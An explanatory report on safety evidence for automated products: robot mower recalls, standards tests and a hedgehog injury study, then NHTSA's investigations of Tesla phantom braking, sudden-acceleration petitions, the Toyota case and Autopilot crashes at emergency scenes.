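The two regulators also give different numbers of fires. The British notice lists five mower fires, while the American one lists five reports of overheating, two of them fires. These may be the same five incidents, with the British regulator counting every overheated battery as a fire, or separate ones, so the total could be anywhere from two fires to seven.

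### STIHL: docking stations and moisture

In March 2023 STIHL recalled about 2,700 docking stations for its iMOW robot mowers because moisture could short-circuit the circuit board. The company had received eight reports of overheating, including two fires, and no reports of injuries, according to CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023). Liquid could also short-circuit iRobot's Clean Base, but only if the Roomba carried it there. A mower's dock usually stands outdoors, exposed to rain and dew.

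The recall came more than six years after dealers began selling the iMOW with these stations in January 2017. A software update could not fix the circuit board, and STIHL offered free repairs at owners' homes.

The three mower recalls compare as follows. The yearly rates again assume steady sales.

| | LawnBott | Husqvarna Automower AWD | STIHL iMOW dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall date | April 2008 | February 2022 | March 2023 |
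| US units (about) | 530 | 1,400 | 2,700 |
| Reports | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Reports per 10,000 units | 19 | 36 | 30 |
| Average time since sale | 16 months | 15 months | 41 months |
| Reports per 10,000 units per year | 14 | 28 | 9 |

The LawnBott rate means very little because it is based on a single report. The other two rates are high compared with those for the Aiper pool robots, at 6 to 8 reports per 10,000 units. One reason may be that mower owners are more likely to report faults, having paid up to $4,500, often to a dealer they could call when something burned.

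### What testers found

Recall notices mostly describe faults that owners had already encountered. Testers can look for hazards before anyone gets hurt, and in Europe they have repeatedly examined what robot mowers do to feet and hands.

Authorities from eight European countries had a laboratory test 25 lawnmowers, seven of them robotic, according to *Testing of Lawnmowers Completed* (2014) by PROSAFE, an organization of European market surveillance officials. The tests found non-compliance in 68% of cases, and the authorities considered just under half of these major. If each mower counted as one case, 17 failed and 8 passed. PROSAFE gave no separate figure for robots, so all seven could have passed, or none.

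The 68% is also not an estimate for the whole market, because authorities choose samples to find unsafe products. PROSAFE warns that the results are not statistically valid. Some failures may not have been dangerous, since EU law also limits mowers' noise and electromagnetic interference.

Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organization, tested eight robot mowers in 2018. All of them recognized a standing child as an obstacle, but two did not stop for a crawling child and drove over the dummy feet, The Star reported. The testers took half a point off every mower's overall score because of safety concerns and graded none above "satisfactory".

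The results for feet had improved by 2022, when the sensors stopped the blades before any mower injured the child's test foot, according to *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022), an article on the retail site Galaxus. But almost all the mowers cut a wooden stick, four centimetres thick and 55 centimetres long, that stood in for a child's arm. The exception was the Einhell Freelexo, whose mowing was only "satisfactory". Safety made up ten percent of the overall score. The test covered eight models, according to The Star's *Cutting edge robot mowers won't stop for toddler fingers, tests show*.

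Jungfer (2024), in *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"*, reports that seven of eight mowers met the European safety standard for children's feet in 2024. Stiftung Warentest applied stricter criteria and marked down all eight, but gave a "sufficient" where a safety failure would normally have earned a "poor".

The 2024 test also found a steering problem, which none of the three recalls involved. Two mowers, from Einhell and Worx, used cameras instead of a boundary wire, and both had trouble when the strip around the lawn was too narrow. One repeatedly headed for the neighbour's lawn, apparently stopped only by the fence. According to Digitec's *Robot mower tested* (2025), the German magazine *selbst ist der Mann* tested eight mowers that can work without a wire in 2025, and one failed because of safety problems.

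Other consumer groups run similar checks. Consumer NZ puts a fake foot in the mower's path and penalizes any model that keeps moving forward and cutting. It considers this its most important safety test for robot mowers.

These tests show what a mower does when it meets a foot or an arm, but not how often children get hurt. Hospital records give some idea of that. Koskimäki and Sinikumpu (2026), in *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment*, found ten children under 13 whom surgeons at Oulu University Hospital in Finland treated for mower injuries between 2009 and 2023. Ride-on mowers caused eight of the injuries, which leaves at most two for all other types, including robots. The study does not establish that robot mowers are safer, because it covers one hospital and would need a count of how many families owned each type. It does suggest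 that a danger testers can produce quickly may take many years to appear in a hospital's records.

### How the European standard changed

A robot mower built to the European standard EN 50636-2-107 is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of EU machinery law, so the details of the standard's tests matter a great deal.

The British committee voted against the first version of the standard, according to *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015). BSI, the British standards body, had to publish it anyway, but added a note that the committee was concerned that the 60° angle at which the lift sensor operates was excessive. If the sensor reacts only at that angle, someone can tip a mower far enough to reach underneath while the blades are still turning. The LawnBott had much the same problem seven years earlier.

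The 2015 version of the European standard, EN 50636-2-107, had a test for an adult's foot but none for a child's. *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2017), the international counterpart from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), added a test for a standing child's foot. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, followed in January 2018 with *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A1:2018*, an amendment meant to add a foot test for children.

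In the adult and standing-child tests, the mower stands still on a hard, flat surface. The tester pushes an artificial foot against the housing from all sides, with a force of up to 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. The foot must not enter the path of the blades. A mower can pass because of the shape of its housing, even if its sensors don't work.

CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2020) introduced the kneeling-child test in January 2020. The mower runs in automatic mode when it meets the foot, so its sensors and software can affect the result. CENELEC approved the amendment in September 2019, after Stiftung Warentest had seen mowers drive over a crawling child's feet. The German test may have prompted the change, but the foreword doesn't include a reason for it. The better foot results in 2022 may reflect manufacturers designing for the new test or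 a different choice of models.

A third amendment, CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), set or revised several limits on the machine's behaviour:

- The blades must stop within two seconds once a lift or tilt sensor reacts.
- The mower must not cross the boundary of its working area by more than its own length.
- If it loses the signal that marks the area, it must stop cutting within five seconds.

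A mower like the LawnBott, whose blades kept turning in the air, would fail the first requirement. The other two requirements relate to the kind of problem the camera mowers had in 2024.

Such changes take years to reach mowers on sale. Manufacturers could rely on the version without the 2021 amendment until October 11, 2023, according to *Safety of household and similar appliances* in the Czech database Information system Product regulation. The IEC changed its rule on obstruction sensors in 2021, and VDE's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2025), published in December 2025, is a German draft for making the same change in Europe. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/FprA4:2026* (2026) is the final draft of the European amendment. The standard also does not apply to mowers built before its publication, so older machines may stay in use for years without ever having been tested for contact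 with a child's foot.

### Hedgehogs

An injured hedgehog has nobody to complain about a mower on its behalf, as a child's parents can. Hedgehogs also tend to hide when they are hurt, so many injured ones probably die unfound. By 2021 people in several European countries suspected that robot mowers were injuring hedgehogs, but the evidence was largely rumours, press articles and animals that arrived at rescue centres with cuts of uncertain origin.

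In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) reported the first systematic test they knew of involving robot mowers and hedgehogs. They tested 18 mower models on 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rehabilitation centres without visible injuries. Each model drove at hedgehogs from four weight classes in three positions: on the side with the back towards the mower, on the side with the belly towards it, and standing. This made 12 tests per model and 216 in all. The mower usually started three metres away so that it would reach full speed.

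The researchers graded each result. In the mildest cases, the mower nudged or flipped the hedgehog and turned away. In the next grade, it drove onto the animal, but the blades either stopped or did not break the skin. The worst grade ranged from a small puncture wound to the loss of limbs and, in one case, partial decapitation.

No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, including the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. No mower detected the young animals under 200 grams, but in 36 of the 54 tests with them the mower passed over the body and left no visible injury, because the hedgehog was lower than the blades. The researchers left those 36 tests out of their comparisons. The blades injured the hedgehog in 45 of the remaining 180 tests.

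Results varied widely by model. The Gardena Sileno Life only nudged or flipped the hedgehog in the ten tests that counted, while the Honda Miimo HRM 3000 injured it in eight of nine tests and a STIHL iMow 422 in eight of ten. An Ambrogio mower from Zucchetti, the company that made the LawnBott, injured it in seven of eleven. The US recall of docks for the iMow line concerns only fire and gives no information about the mowers' blades.

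Blade type seems to explain much of this. Fixed blades caused injuries in 27 of 50 tests (54%), compared with 18 of 130 (14%) for pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass. Mowers with a skid plate, which shields the blades from below, caused injuries in 1 of 38 tests (3%), compared with 44 of 142 (31%) for mowers without one.

The p-values overstate the strength of these comparisons. Only five models had fixed blades, and repeated tests of the same model are not independent evidence about a blade type. Some features also occurred together. Every front-wheel-drive model had pivoting blades, for example, so the apparent benefit of front-wheel drive may come from the blades.

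Rasmussen and colleagues tested mowers on dead hedgehogs, which can't run away or curl up. A live hedgehog can cover up to 50 metres a minute, while the top speed of Husqvarna's robot mowers is 21 to 39 metres a minute, depending on the model. The researchers could not estimate how often hedgehogs and mowers meet, so their results give the chance of injury in a collision, not the number of hedgehogs hurt. Recall notices, by contrast, give a number of reports, but they don't show how likely harm was in each encounter.

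The researchers recommended checking the lawn before mowing and not running mowers at night, when hedgehogs are active. The OECD's *Robotic Lawn Mowers Cause Harm to Hedgehogs, Prompting Calls for Nighttime Ban* reports that in 2026 Germany's Green Party proposed a national ban on night mowing, along with mandatory software updates. An update could presumably enforce such a ban by keeping mowers docked after dark. This would work even for mowers that cannot detect hedgehogs, but it would not protect hedgehogs during the day, when they are sometimes active.

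The OECD's AI incident monitor, whose summaries are AI-generated, lists the proposal as a "hazard" (something that could plausibly lead to harm) rather than an "incident" because the article behind the entry describes no actual case of harm. The same entry mentions reports that the mowers frequently injure or kill hedgehogs, but anyone who counts only the monitor's incidents will miss these reports.

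## Complaints of unexpected braking and acceleration

NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's "phantom braking" without a recall, although the agency and the company held more than 25,000 reports between them. Each of the three mower recalls rested on eight reports or fewer. NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation of about 695,000 cars on February 16, 2022, after owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars reported that their cars braked on the open road for no reason. On July 2, 2026, it announced that it had closed the case, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

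### How the cars braked

The fault appeared only when a driver-assistance system was on. The simplest system, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Autopilot also steers, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) takes on more of the driving. The driver must supervise all three.

According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing summary from its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI), the typical complaint involved a car that lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, although the driver could see no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes.

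That range covers very different experiences. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is gentle braking, like slowing for a distant red light. Losing 20 mph in one second takes nearly all the grip tires have on a dry road.

The main danger is being hit from behind. Suppose a Tesla loses 20 mph over three seconds while another car follows at 70 mph. If the following driver does nothing, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. A driver who keeps a two-second distance starts 63 metres back and still has about five seconds to react when the slowdown ends, but one who follows half a second behind starts 16 metres back and has almost reached the Tesla by then. NHTSA concluded that the slowdowns did not reduce the distance between cars enough to lead to a collision, which is more convincing for a two-second gap than for a half-second one.

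In mid-2021 Tesla had switched from using radar and cameras together to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data was consistent with this change, but it did not name the change as the cause. The shadows are also evidence of a link, since a shadow can look like an object to a camera but does not reflect radar. However, complaints to NHTSA began to rise only in November 2021, some months after the switch, so a later software version, rising sales or publicity probably played a part too.

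Tesla released over-the-air update 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022, the month NHTSA opened its case, and update 2022.4.5.17 in March. Both changed parts of the software that affect unexpected slowing.

NHTSA's definition of the fault changed during the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), a letter to Tesla, defined it as false collision warnings, unnecessary emergency braking, and excessive or unrequested braking. By the closing summary, NHTSA treated automatic emergency braking separately, because that system runs whether or not driver assistance is on and warns the driver with sounds and lights. The summary does not make clear whether its counts still include owners who complained about false emergency braking.

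### Reading the closing document

NHTSA lists these counts for the whole case:

| Column in the summary | Incidents |
|---|---|
| ODI (complaints to NHTSA) | 1,182 |
| Manufacturer (reports held by Tesla) | 25,731 |
| Early-warning death and injury reports | 0 |
| Other ("count of unique VIN's") | 3,547 |
| Total, without duplicates | 25,900 |
| Early-warning field reports | 0 |

Tesla had about 22 reports of the fault for every complaint that reached NHTSA, so the public complaint database held less than 5% of the reports the two organizations knew about. The early-warning columns did not help, perhaps because companies mostly submit totals for consumer complaints rather than individual accounts.

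The first two numbers add up to 26,913, which is 1,013 more than the total. NHTSA says the total excludes duplicates that Tesla had also received. This probably means that 1,013 of the 1,182 complaints to NHTSA, or 86%, were already in Tesla's files, and only 169 were new.

This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many incidents reached neither organization. If Tesla had received reports of 86% of all incidents, its 25,731 reports would imply a total of about 30,000, with about 4,000 recorded by neither. The real number is almost certainly higher, because people who take the trouble to write to a federal agency are more likely than others to have complained to the company first, and a driver who pressed the accelerator and carried on may have told no one.

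The figure of 3,547 vehicle identification numbers (VINs) is harder to interpret. Each VIN identifies one car, but NHTSA does not explain which reports the figure covers. If it covers all 25,900, each car accounts for about seven reports on average, and 0.5% of the 695,000 cars had the problem. If it covers only some of them, and most of the rest came from different cars, the share could be as high as 3.7%. Dividing the total number of reports by the number of cars could therefore overstate the share of cars with the problem by a factor of seven.

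There is also no rate per mile. In 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the latest known mileage of each car, and for the same data on 2023 and 2024 models as a comparison group. The closing summary includes neither. NHTSA also asked for the speed and deceleration in each of 148 clips, presumably recordings from the cars, that Tesla had already identified in earlier answers as false-positive slowdowns. The summary omits those results, which would have been better evidence of how hard the cars braked than drivers' estimates.

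The table shows no crashes, fires, injuries or deaths in any column, and NHTSA wrote that it had identified no collisions. Because there were almost 26,000 reports, this is good evidence that phantom braking rarely led to a crash that the Tesla's owner blamed on it. It is weaker evidence about rear-end crashes in general, because police usually blame the driver behind, who is unlikely to know that the Tesla's software had braked.

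The preliminary evaluation took more than 52 months, against NHTSA's target of eight. The agency sent its first set of questions in May 2022 and its second more than two years later. When it closed the case, it said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists, but news readers could easily have thought it was.

### What a rise in complaints can prove

Complaints to NHTSA about phantom braking rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by February 16, 2022, which led the agency to open an investigation. The rise could have come from more faults or from more people reporting them.

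The share of owners who complain can change from month to month. If 1% of 100,000 cars brake for no reason each month and 5% of those owners write to NHTSA, it receives 50 complaints a month. If the news then prompts 15% to write, it receives 150, a rise about as steep as the real one, even though the cars haven't changed.

NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with media reports, the opening of its own investigation, and recall 21V846, which Tesla filed in late 2021 for cars running a test version of FSD that could give false collision warnings and brake for emergencies that did not exist. An owner who read about the recall could easily have recognized a similar problem in their own car and learned that NHTSA wanted to hear about it. Of the 1,182 complaints, 868 arrived after NHTSA opened the investigation, so nearly three quarters came from people who could already have heard about it.

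The complaints may still be accurate. Publicity can prompt drivers to report real incidents, but it can also lead them to mistake ordinary braking, which they would otherwise have forgotten, for a defect. It can hardly explain the 148 clips. The accounts also agreed on details such as clear weather and an empty lane, though people who have read the same article may repeat what it described.

Dates can help separate the effect of publicity from that of a software change. A complaint to NHTSA records both when the incident happened and when the owner reported it. If the number of incidents per month stays level while the number of complaints jumps, publicity is the likely cause. If incidents jump after a software release but before any news coverage, the software is the more likely cause. The closing summary does not break down the complaints this way.

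A fall in complaints doesn't by itself show that a problem has been fixed. NHTSA counted 45 incidents of unexpected braking in Teslas in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla's updates may have fixed most of the problem, but by then the news had also faded, and owners may have got used to the braking or stopped using the system. If the yearly figures refer to complaints to NHTSA, about 800 arrived between the opening of the case and the end of 2023, most of them probably after the first update. Some of those would be late reports of earlier incidents. Without monthly figures for 2022 and 2023, it isn't possible to tell whether complaints dropped in the weeks after the updates, which would be strong evidence that the updates worked, or fell gradually over two years.

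### Sudden acceleration

Complaints that Teslas speed up by themselves are fewer but much more serious. On December 4, 2026, NHTSA denied a petition to recall an estimated 2.2 million Teslas and concluded that driver error was the likely cause of the incidents, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026). AutoSpies' *Feds Slam The Door On Tesla Sudden Acceleration Claims* (2026), a second-hand account citing NHTSA's closing document, lists 336 complaints, including 250 crashes or fires, 94 injuries and three deaths.

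About three in four of the acceleration complaints involved a crash or fire, mostly crashes, compared with none of the 1,182 complaints about phantom braking. Many milder surges may go unreported. We would also expect a high share of crashes if drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, because a driver who notices the mistake in time has nothing to complain about.

Members of the public can petition NHTSA to look into a suspected defect, and the agency then grants or denies the petition. It has denied three about acceleration in Teslas:

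| | Sparks | Lakafossis | Belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | December 2019 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| Denied | January 2021 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| Alleged cause | Unidentified defect | Controls that invite pedal errors | Electrical fault that imitates a pressed pedal |
| Cars | 662,109 | All Teslas since 2013 | 2.2 million (estimate) |

Brian Sparks's petition cited 232 complaints, 203 of them about crashes (Insurance Journal, 2021). NHTSA reviewed 246 incidents and blamed "pedal misapplication", meaning that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake (*ODI Resume*, 2021). In its formal notice, NHTSA (2021) more cautiously found insufficient evidence to warrant further action at that time. The main evidence was recorder or log data from the cars, which NHTSA had for 118 crashes. In 97% of those crashes, the accelerator pedal reading had reached 85% or more.

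### The argument over the pedal data

Ronald Belt asked NHTSA to reconsider that decision. His paper, *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), argues that an electrical fault can produce a high pedal reading while the driver's foot is off the pedal. If so, investigators cannot use the data from the 118 crashes to tell a fault from a driver's mistake, because the log would look the same in both cases.

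NHTSA had relied on several safeguards. The pedal has two sensors that convert its position into voltages with a fixed two-to-one ratio. A separate processor, the Pedal Monitor, checks both signals and independently calculates the motor's torque. If something doesn't match, the system cuts the torque.

Belt drew on the work of Damien Maguire, an Irish electronics engineer who had reverse-engineered the Model 3's inverter, the unit that controls the motor. Both pedal signals go to the same chip in the inverter, which converts voltages into numbers and must be calibrated to do so accurately. Drive Tesla Canada's *Researcher claims faulty inverter design causes sudden unintended acceleration in Tesla vehicles* describes how the fault would arise. Steering while the car is stationary can make the steering motor draw more than 100 amps, which pulls the 12-volt supply down to almost nothing. If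 the chip recalibrates at that moment, it uses a calibration voltage close to zero, and the pedal reading jumps as if someone had pressed the pedal.

Two pedal sensors protect against one of them failing, but less well against an error that affects both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untouched pedal gives readings of 0.4 and 0.2 volts, and a faulty calibration multiplies both by five. The readings become 2 volts and 1 volt, which look like a pressed pedal and still have the expected two-to-one ratio.

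According to Drive Tesla Canada, Belt verified the theory by deliberately giving the inverter a wrong calibration voltage, which caused acceleration without anyone pressing the pedal. The test supports the last step of his argument, but it does not show that the supply voltage falls that far in cars on the road or that the chip ever recalibrates at the wrong moment. Belt proposed either adding a second 12-volt line for the sensors and converters or having software check the calibration voltage before the chip uses it. Tesla could presumably deliver the software check as an over-the-air update.

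When NHTSA opened the case, its *ODI Resume* (2023) described Belt's theory as one about intermittent high current demands on the 12-volt system and estimated that 1.8 million cars were involved. The agency considered his petition, the material he added until mid-2025, consumer complaints and information from Tesla. It found "no basis" for connecting his theory with the reported incidents, according to Lee-Jones's *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (2026), an article on a Tesla enthusiast site. AutoSpies reports that a notice explaining the denial is still to come. Its most important detail will be whether NHTSA had evidence independent of the pedal signal, such as a record of the 12-volt supply just before each crash, because a normal voltage in those seconds would rule out Belt's explanation for that crash.

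Costas Lakafossis, an engineer and accident investigator, accepts that drivers press the wrong pedal but blames Tesla's design for making the mistake easier. In his paper, he writes that carmakers added an interlock in the late 1980s that made drivers of automatic cars press the brake before selecting a gear. He argues that this made wrong-pedal crashes rare, and that powerful, silent electric cars have brought them back. According to Lee-Jones, Lakafossis's petition also criticized one-pedal driving, in which lifting off the accelerator slows the car, so the driver seldom needs the brake.

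NHTSA (2026) denied this petition too. In 2021 the agency had attributed more than a hundred Tesla crashes to pedal errors but found no evidence that the design made such errors more likely. Whether the design contributes to pedal errors is a separate safety question from whether the electronics work. If Lakafossis is right, Tesla would still have something to fix even if every crash were attributed to driver error.

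### Toyota: a federal study and a jury

The same argument about Toyotas had ended with two official bodies reaching different conclusions. In August 2009, a California Highway Patrol officer and his family died in a crash widely blamed on unintended acceleration. NHTSA asked NASA to examine Toyota's electronic throttle. In 2011, NASA's engineers reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents, but cautioned that this did not prove such a fault could not occur. *Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of NHTSA, describes other crashes, including one in Jean Bookout's Camry that killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, and left Bookout in recovery for two months. In its response to the federal study, Safety Research & Strategies (2011) argued that Toyota's mechanical repairs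 addressed only a small part of the problem that thousands of drivers had reported.

Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota. A software expert who had studied the company's code testified that it contained faults that could cause a driver to lose control of the throttle. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

NASA was looking for a fault that it could demonstrate and that would explain a large group of complaints, whereas the jurors had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused one particular crash. The jurors did not need anyone to reproduce the defect.

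NHTSA applied the stricter test. Before denying a Toyota petition in 2015, it sent the company the 163 complaints the petitioner had cited and requested warranty histories and crash-recorder data, according to its notice. In another Toyota document, NHTSA wrote that it knew of no theory of electronic failure that anyone had reproduced in a vehicle under driving conditions. Belt's experiment would not meet that standard because he supplied the wrong voltage himself.

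Without such a standard, NHTSA would have trouble telling a real fault from a plausible story, but the standard is hard to meet when a fault is rare. Suppose an electronic surge occurs on one trip in a million. Engineers would have about a 1% chance of seeing it in 10,000 test trips, yet in a fleet of 2.2 million cars that each make two trips a day, it would happen about four times a day. An individual owner would also be unlikely to reproduce it. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, the National Academies' review of how NHTSA handled such complaints, found that some drivers had taken their cars to a dealer after an incident and been told that nobody could find anything wrong.

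## Autopilot and BlueCruise crashes into stopped vehicles

Phantom braking in Teslas led to more than 25,000 reports, and NHTSA identified no collisions among them. The opposite failure is when a car on driver assistance does not brake for a real obstacle. In its main investigation of such crashes, which also involved Teslas, NHTSA counted 12 owner complaints and 14 deaths.

### Crashes at emergency scenes

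On August 13, 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, of Tesla's Autopilot. It had learned of 11 crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at first responder scenes, where police, firefighters or ambulance crews were dealing with an earlier accident. According to *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2022), investigators later dropped one crash because the vehicle the Tesla hit was standing out of traffic with its lights off. They added six others, some involving trucks that shield road workers, bringing the total to 16.

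All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the type of road Tesla designed Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, to use. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Most of the cars gave a collision warning just before they hit, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half the crashes. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. Most drivers need at least a second to get a foot onto the brake, and a car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres in that time.

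The late handover also affects crash counts, because Autopilot may be off at the moment of impact. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, therefore counts any crash in which the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact.

### Drivers who passed the attention check

Autopilot checked for the driver's hands on the steering wheel and gave visual and sound alerts if the driver seemed disengaged. NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the 16 crashes. In all 11, the car had detected hands on the wheel before impact, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during that use of Autopilot. The same document also says that only two drivers got an alert in the last five minutes. This seems to conflict with the other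 figures, but both accounts support the conclusion that most of the drivers were doing what the car required of them.

The agency also examined 191 Tesla crashes of many kinds and excluded 85 because of outside factors or a lack of information. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver seemed to respond too little or too late. The agency had detailed logs for 43 of the 106, and 37 of those showed the driver's hands on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

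When Autopilot could not detect or respond to an obstacle in time, the driver was the main backup. But with a hand on the wheel, a driver who had stopped watching the road could still pass the check meant to keep drivers ready. The resulting crashes are often severe because neither Autopilot nor the driver slows the car.

### The 956 crashes

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, on June 8, 2022. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied camera video, data logs and event data recorders, which store information such as speed and braking around a crash. The other 510 crashes were from the following year and were reported under the Standing General Order. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs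 for only some, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
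| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Full Self-Driving test version in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA treated the first three types, 467 crashes in total, as relevant to its investigation. Collisions with something in the car's path make up fewer than half of these but include all 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. Some of these collisions involved something other than a parked emergency vehicle. In March 2023, a Model Y in North Carolina seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. That July, another Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path in Warrenton, Virginia.

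Drivers were also inattentive in the crashes where they unintentionally switched off Autosteer. Moving the wheel could cancel Autosteer while cruise control kept the car at speed. Investigators studied 55 of these crashes in depth, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

Some of these numbers are probably too low. NHTSA gives 49 injuries for the 211 frontal collisions, but its table lists injuries only for the 143 it studied in depth. If the 131 crashes with too little information split the same way as the rest, about 74 more would be relevant.

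Only 12 of the 467 relevant crashes, less than 3%, reached NHTSA as complaints from owners, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). NHTSA learned of most of the others through the Standing General Order, the news media or Tesla. Owners may have avoided complaining because they would have to admit, for example, that they were looking at a phone when the car hit a fire truck, and they might expect a lawsuit. Drivers who experienced phantom braking had usually done nothing wrong and could blame the car.

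### How long the drivers had

To find out whether an attentive driver could have avoided the frontal collisions, NHTSA measured the time from when the hazard would have been visible to an engaged driver until impact. It had enough data for 109 of the 143 frontal collisions it studied in depth. The last column of this table is calculated for a car traveling at a steady 70 mph.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share | Distance covered at 70 mph |
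|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 313 metres or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 156 to 313 metres |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 63 to 156 metres |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Less than 63 metres |

A car travelling at 70 mph needs about 117 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared. At 70 mph, the car would cover that distance in 3.7 seconds. A driver with five seconds could stop in time, as could the drivers in at least 59 of the 109 crashes if their speeds were similar. A driver with three seconds would still hit a stationary vehicle, but at about 40 mph, with a third of the car's original energy. With two seconds, braking would cut the speed only to about 62 mph, so steering would probably matter more.

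NHTSA could establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered less than a second before impact or not at all.

These measurements are good evidence that the crashes were avoidable, but weaker evidence that Autopilot made drivers inattentive. People also look away and hit stopped vehicles in cars without driver assistance, and a collection of crashes leaves out the times when an Autopilot user saw the hazard and braked. Investigators also had to judge when an attentive driver would have noticed each hazard, and a hazard is easier to notice for someone who already knows where it is.

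The case against Tesla's design therefore depends heavily on a comparison with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. NHTSA sent questions to twelve of these manufacturers, tested some of their cars, and concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on drivers with a permissive system. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and Autosteer then switched off, which could discourage drivers from steering. Other systems that the agency tested paused their lane centering and resumed it automatically. The agency also thought that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much, while rivals generally used words such as "assist".

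In its 2022 document, NHTSA had already written that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. Lakafossis made a similar argument about Tesla's pedals, but in that case NHTSA had found no evidence that the design made errors more likely. With Autopilot, NHTSA could compare Tesla's design with the other systems. Jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* also had to consider how a driver's mistakes and Autopilot's design contributed to a crash.

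### What Tesla's remote data missed

Tesla's record of crashes is incomplete, even though its cars can send crash data to the company over a mobile connection. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot on that were missing from this data, and concluded that Tesla was unaware of some severe ones.

Tesla does not receive data on every crash. To send it, the car needs mobile coverage and a working antenna after the crash. Even then, Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off an explosive safety device, such as an airbag, a seat belt pre-tensioner or the mechanism that raises the hood to protect a pedestrian. Airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021.

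If police record crashes involving 1,000 Teslas and airbags deploy in 18% of them, that is 180 crashes. If one in ten of those 180 cars has no signal or a broken antenna, Tesla receives data for 162, or about a sixth of the total. The share for Autopilot crashes is probably higher, because highway collisions tend to be violent and other explosive safety devices also trigger a data transmission. But the 18% covers all vehicles, and nobody has published the equivalent figure for Autopilot.

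This gap also affects Tesla's own safety statistics, which typically give the number of miles driven per crash with one of these deployments. They leave out low-speed collisions that only dent a bumper. Tesla uses the same measure for driving without Autopilot, so the omission doesn't necessarily make the comparison unfair, but the statistics can't give the rate of all crashes.

Other manufacturers may know even less, because most of those that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to file a claim after a crash. Tesla's crashes dominate the record, perhaps partly because Tesla hears about more of them. NHTSA accepted that remote data explained some, but not all, of the difference between manufacturers, and said that it had not relied on a simple comparison of report counts. It also considered how long each hazard was visible, whether the crash was avoidable, and what the car and driver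 did.

### The recall and Tesla's objection

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between October 16 and December 4, 2023. Tesla decided on a recall on December 5 and filed its report on December 12, the last day allowed under the five-working-day rule. Recall 23V-838 covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that in certain circumstances "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" of Autosteer. The recall came nearly six years after the earliest crash on NHTSA's list, which happened in Culver City, California, in January 2018.

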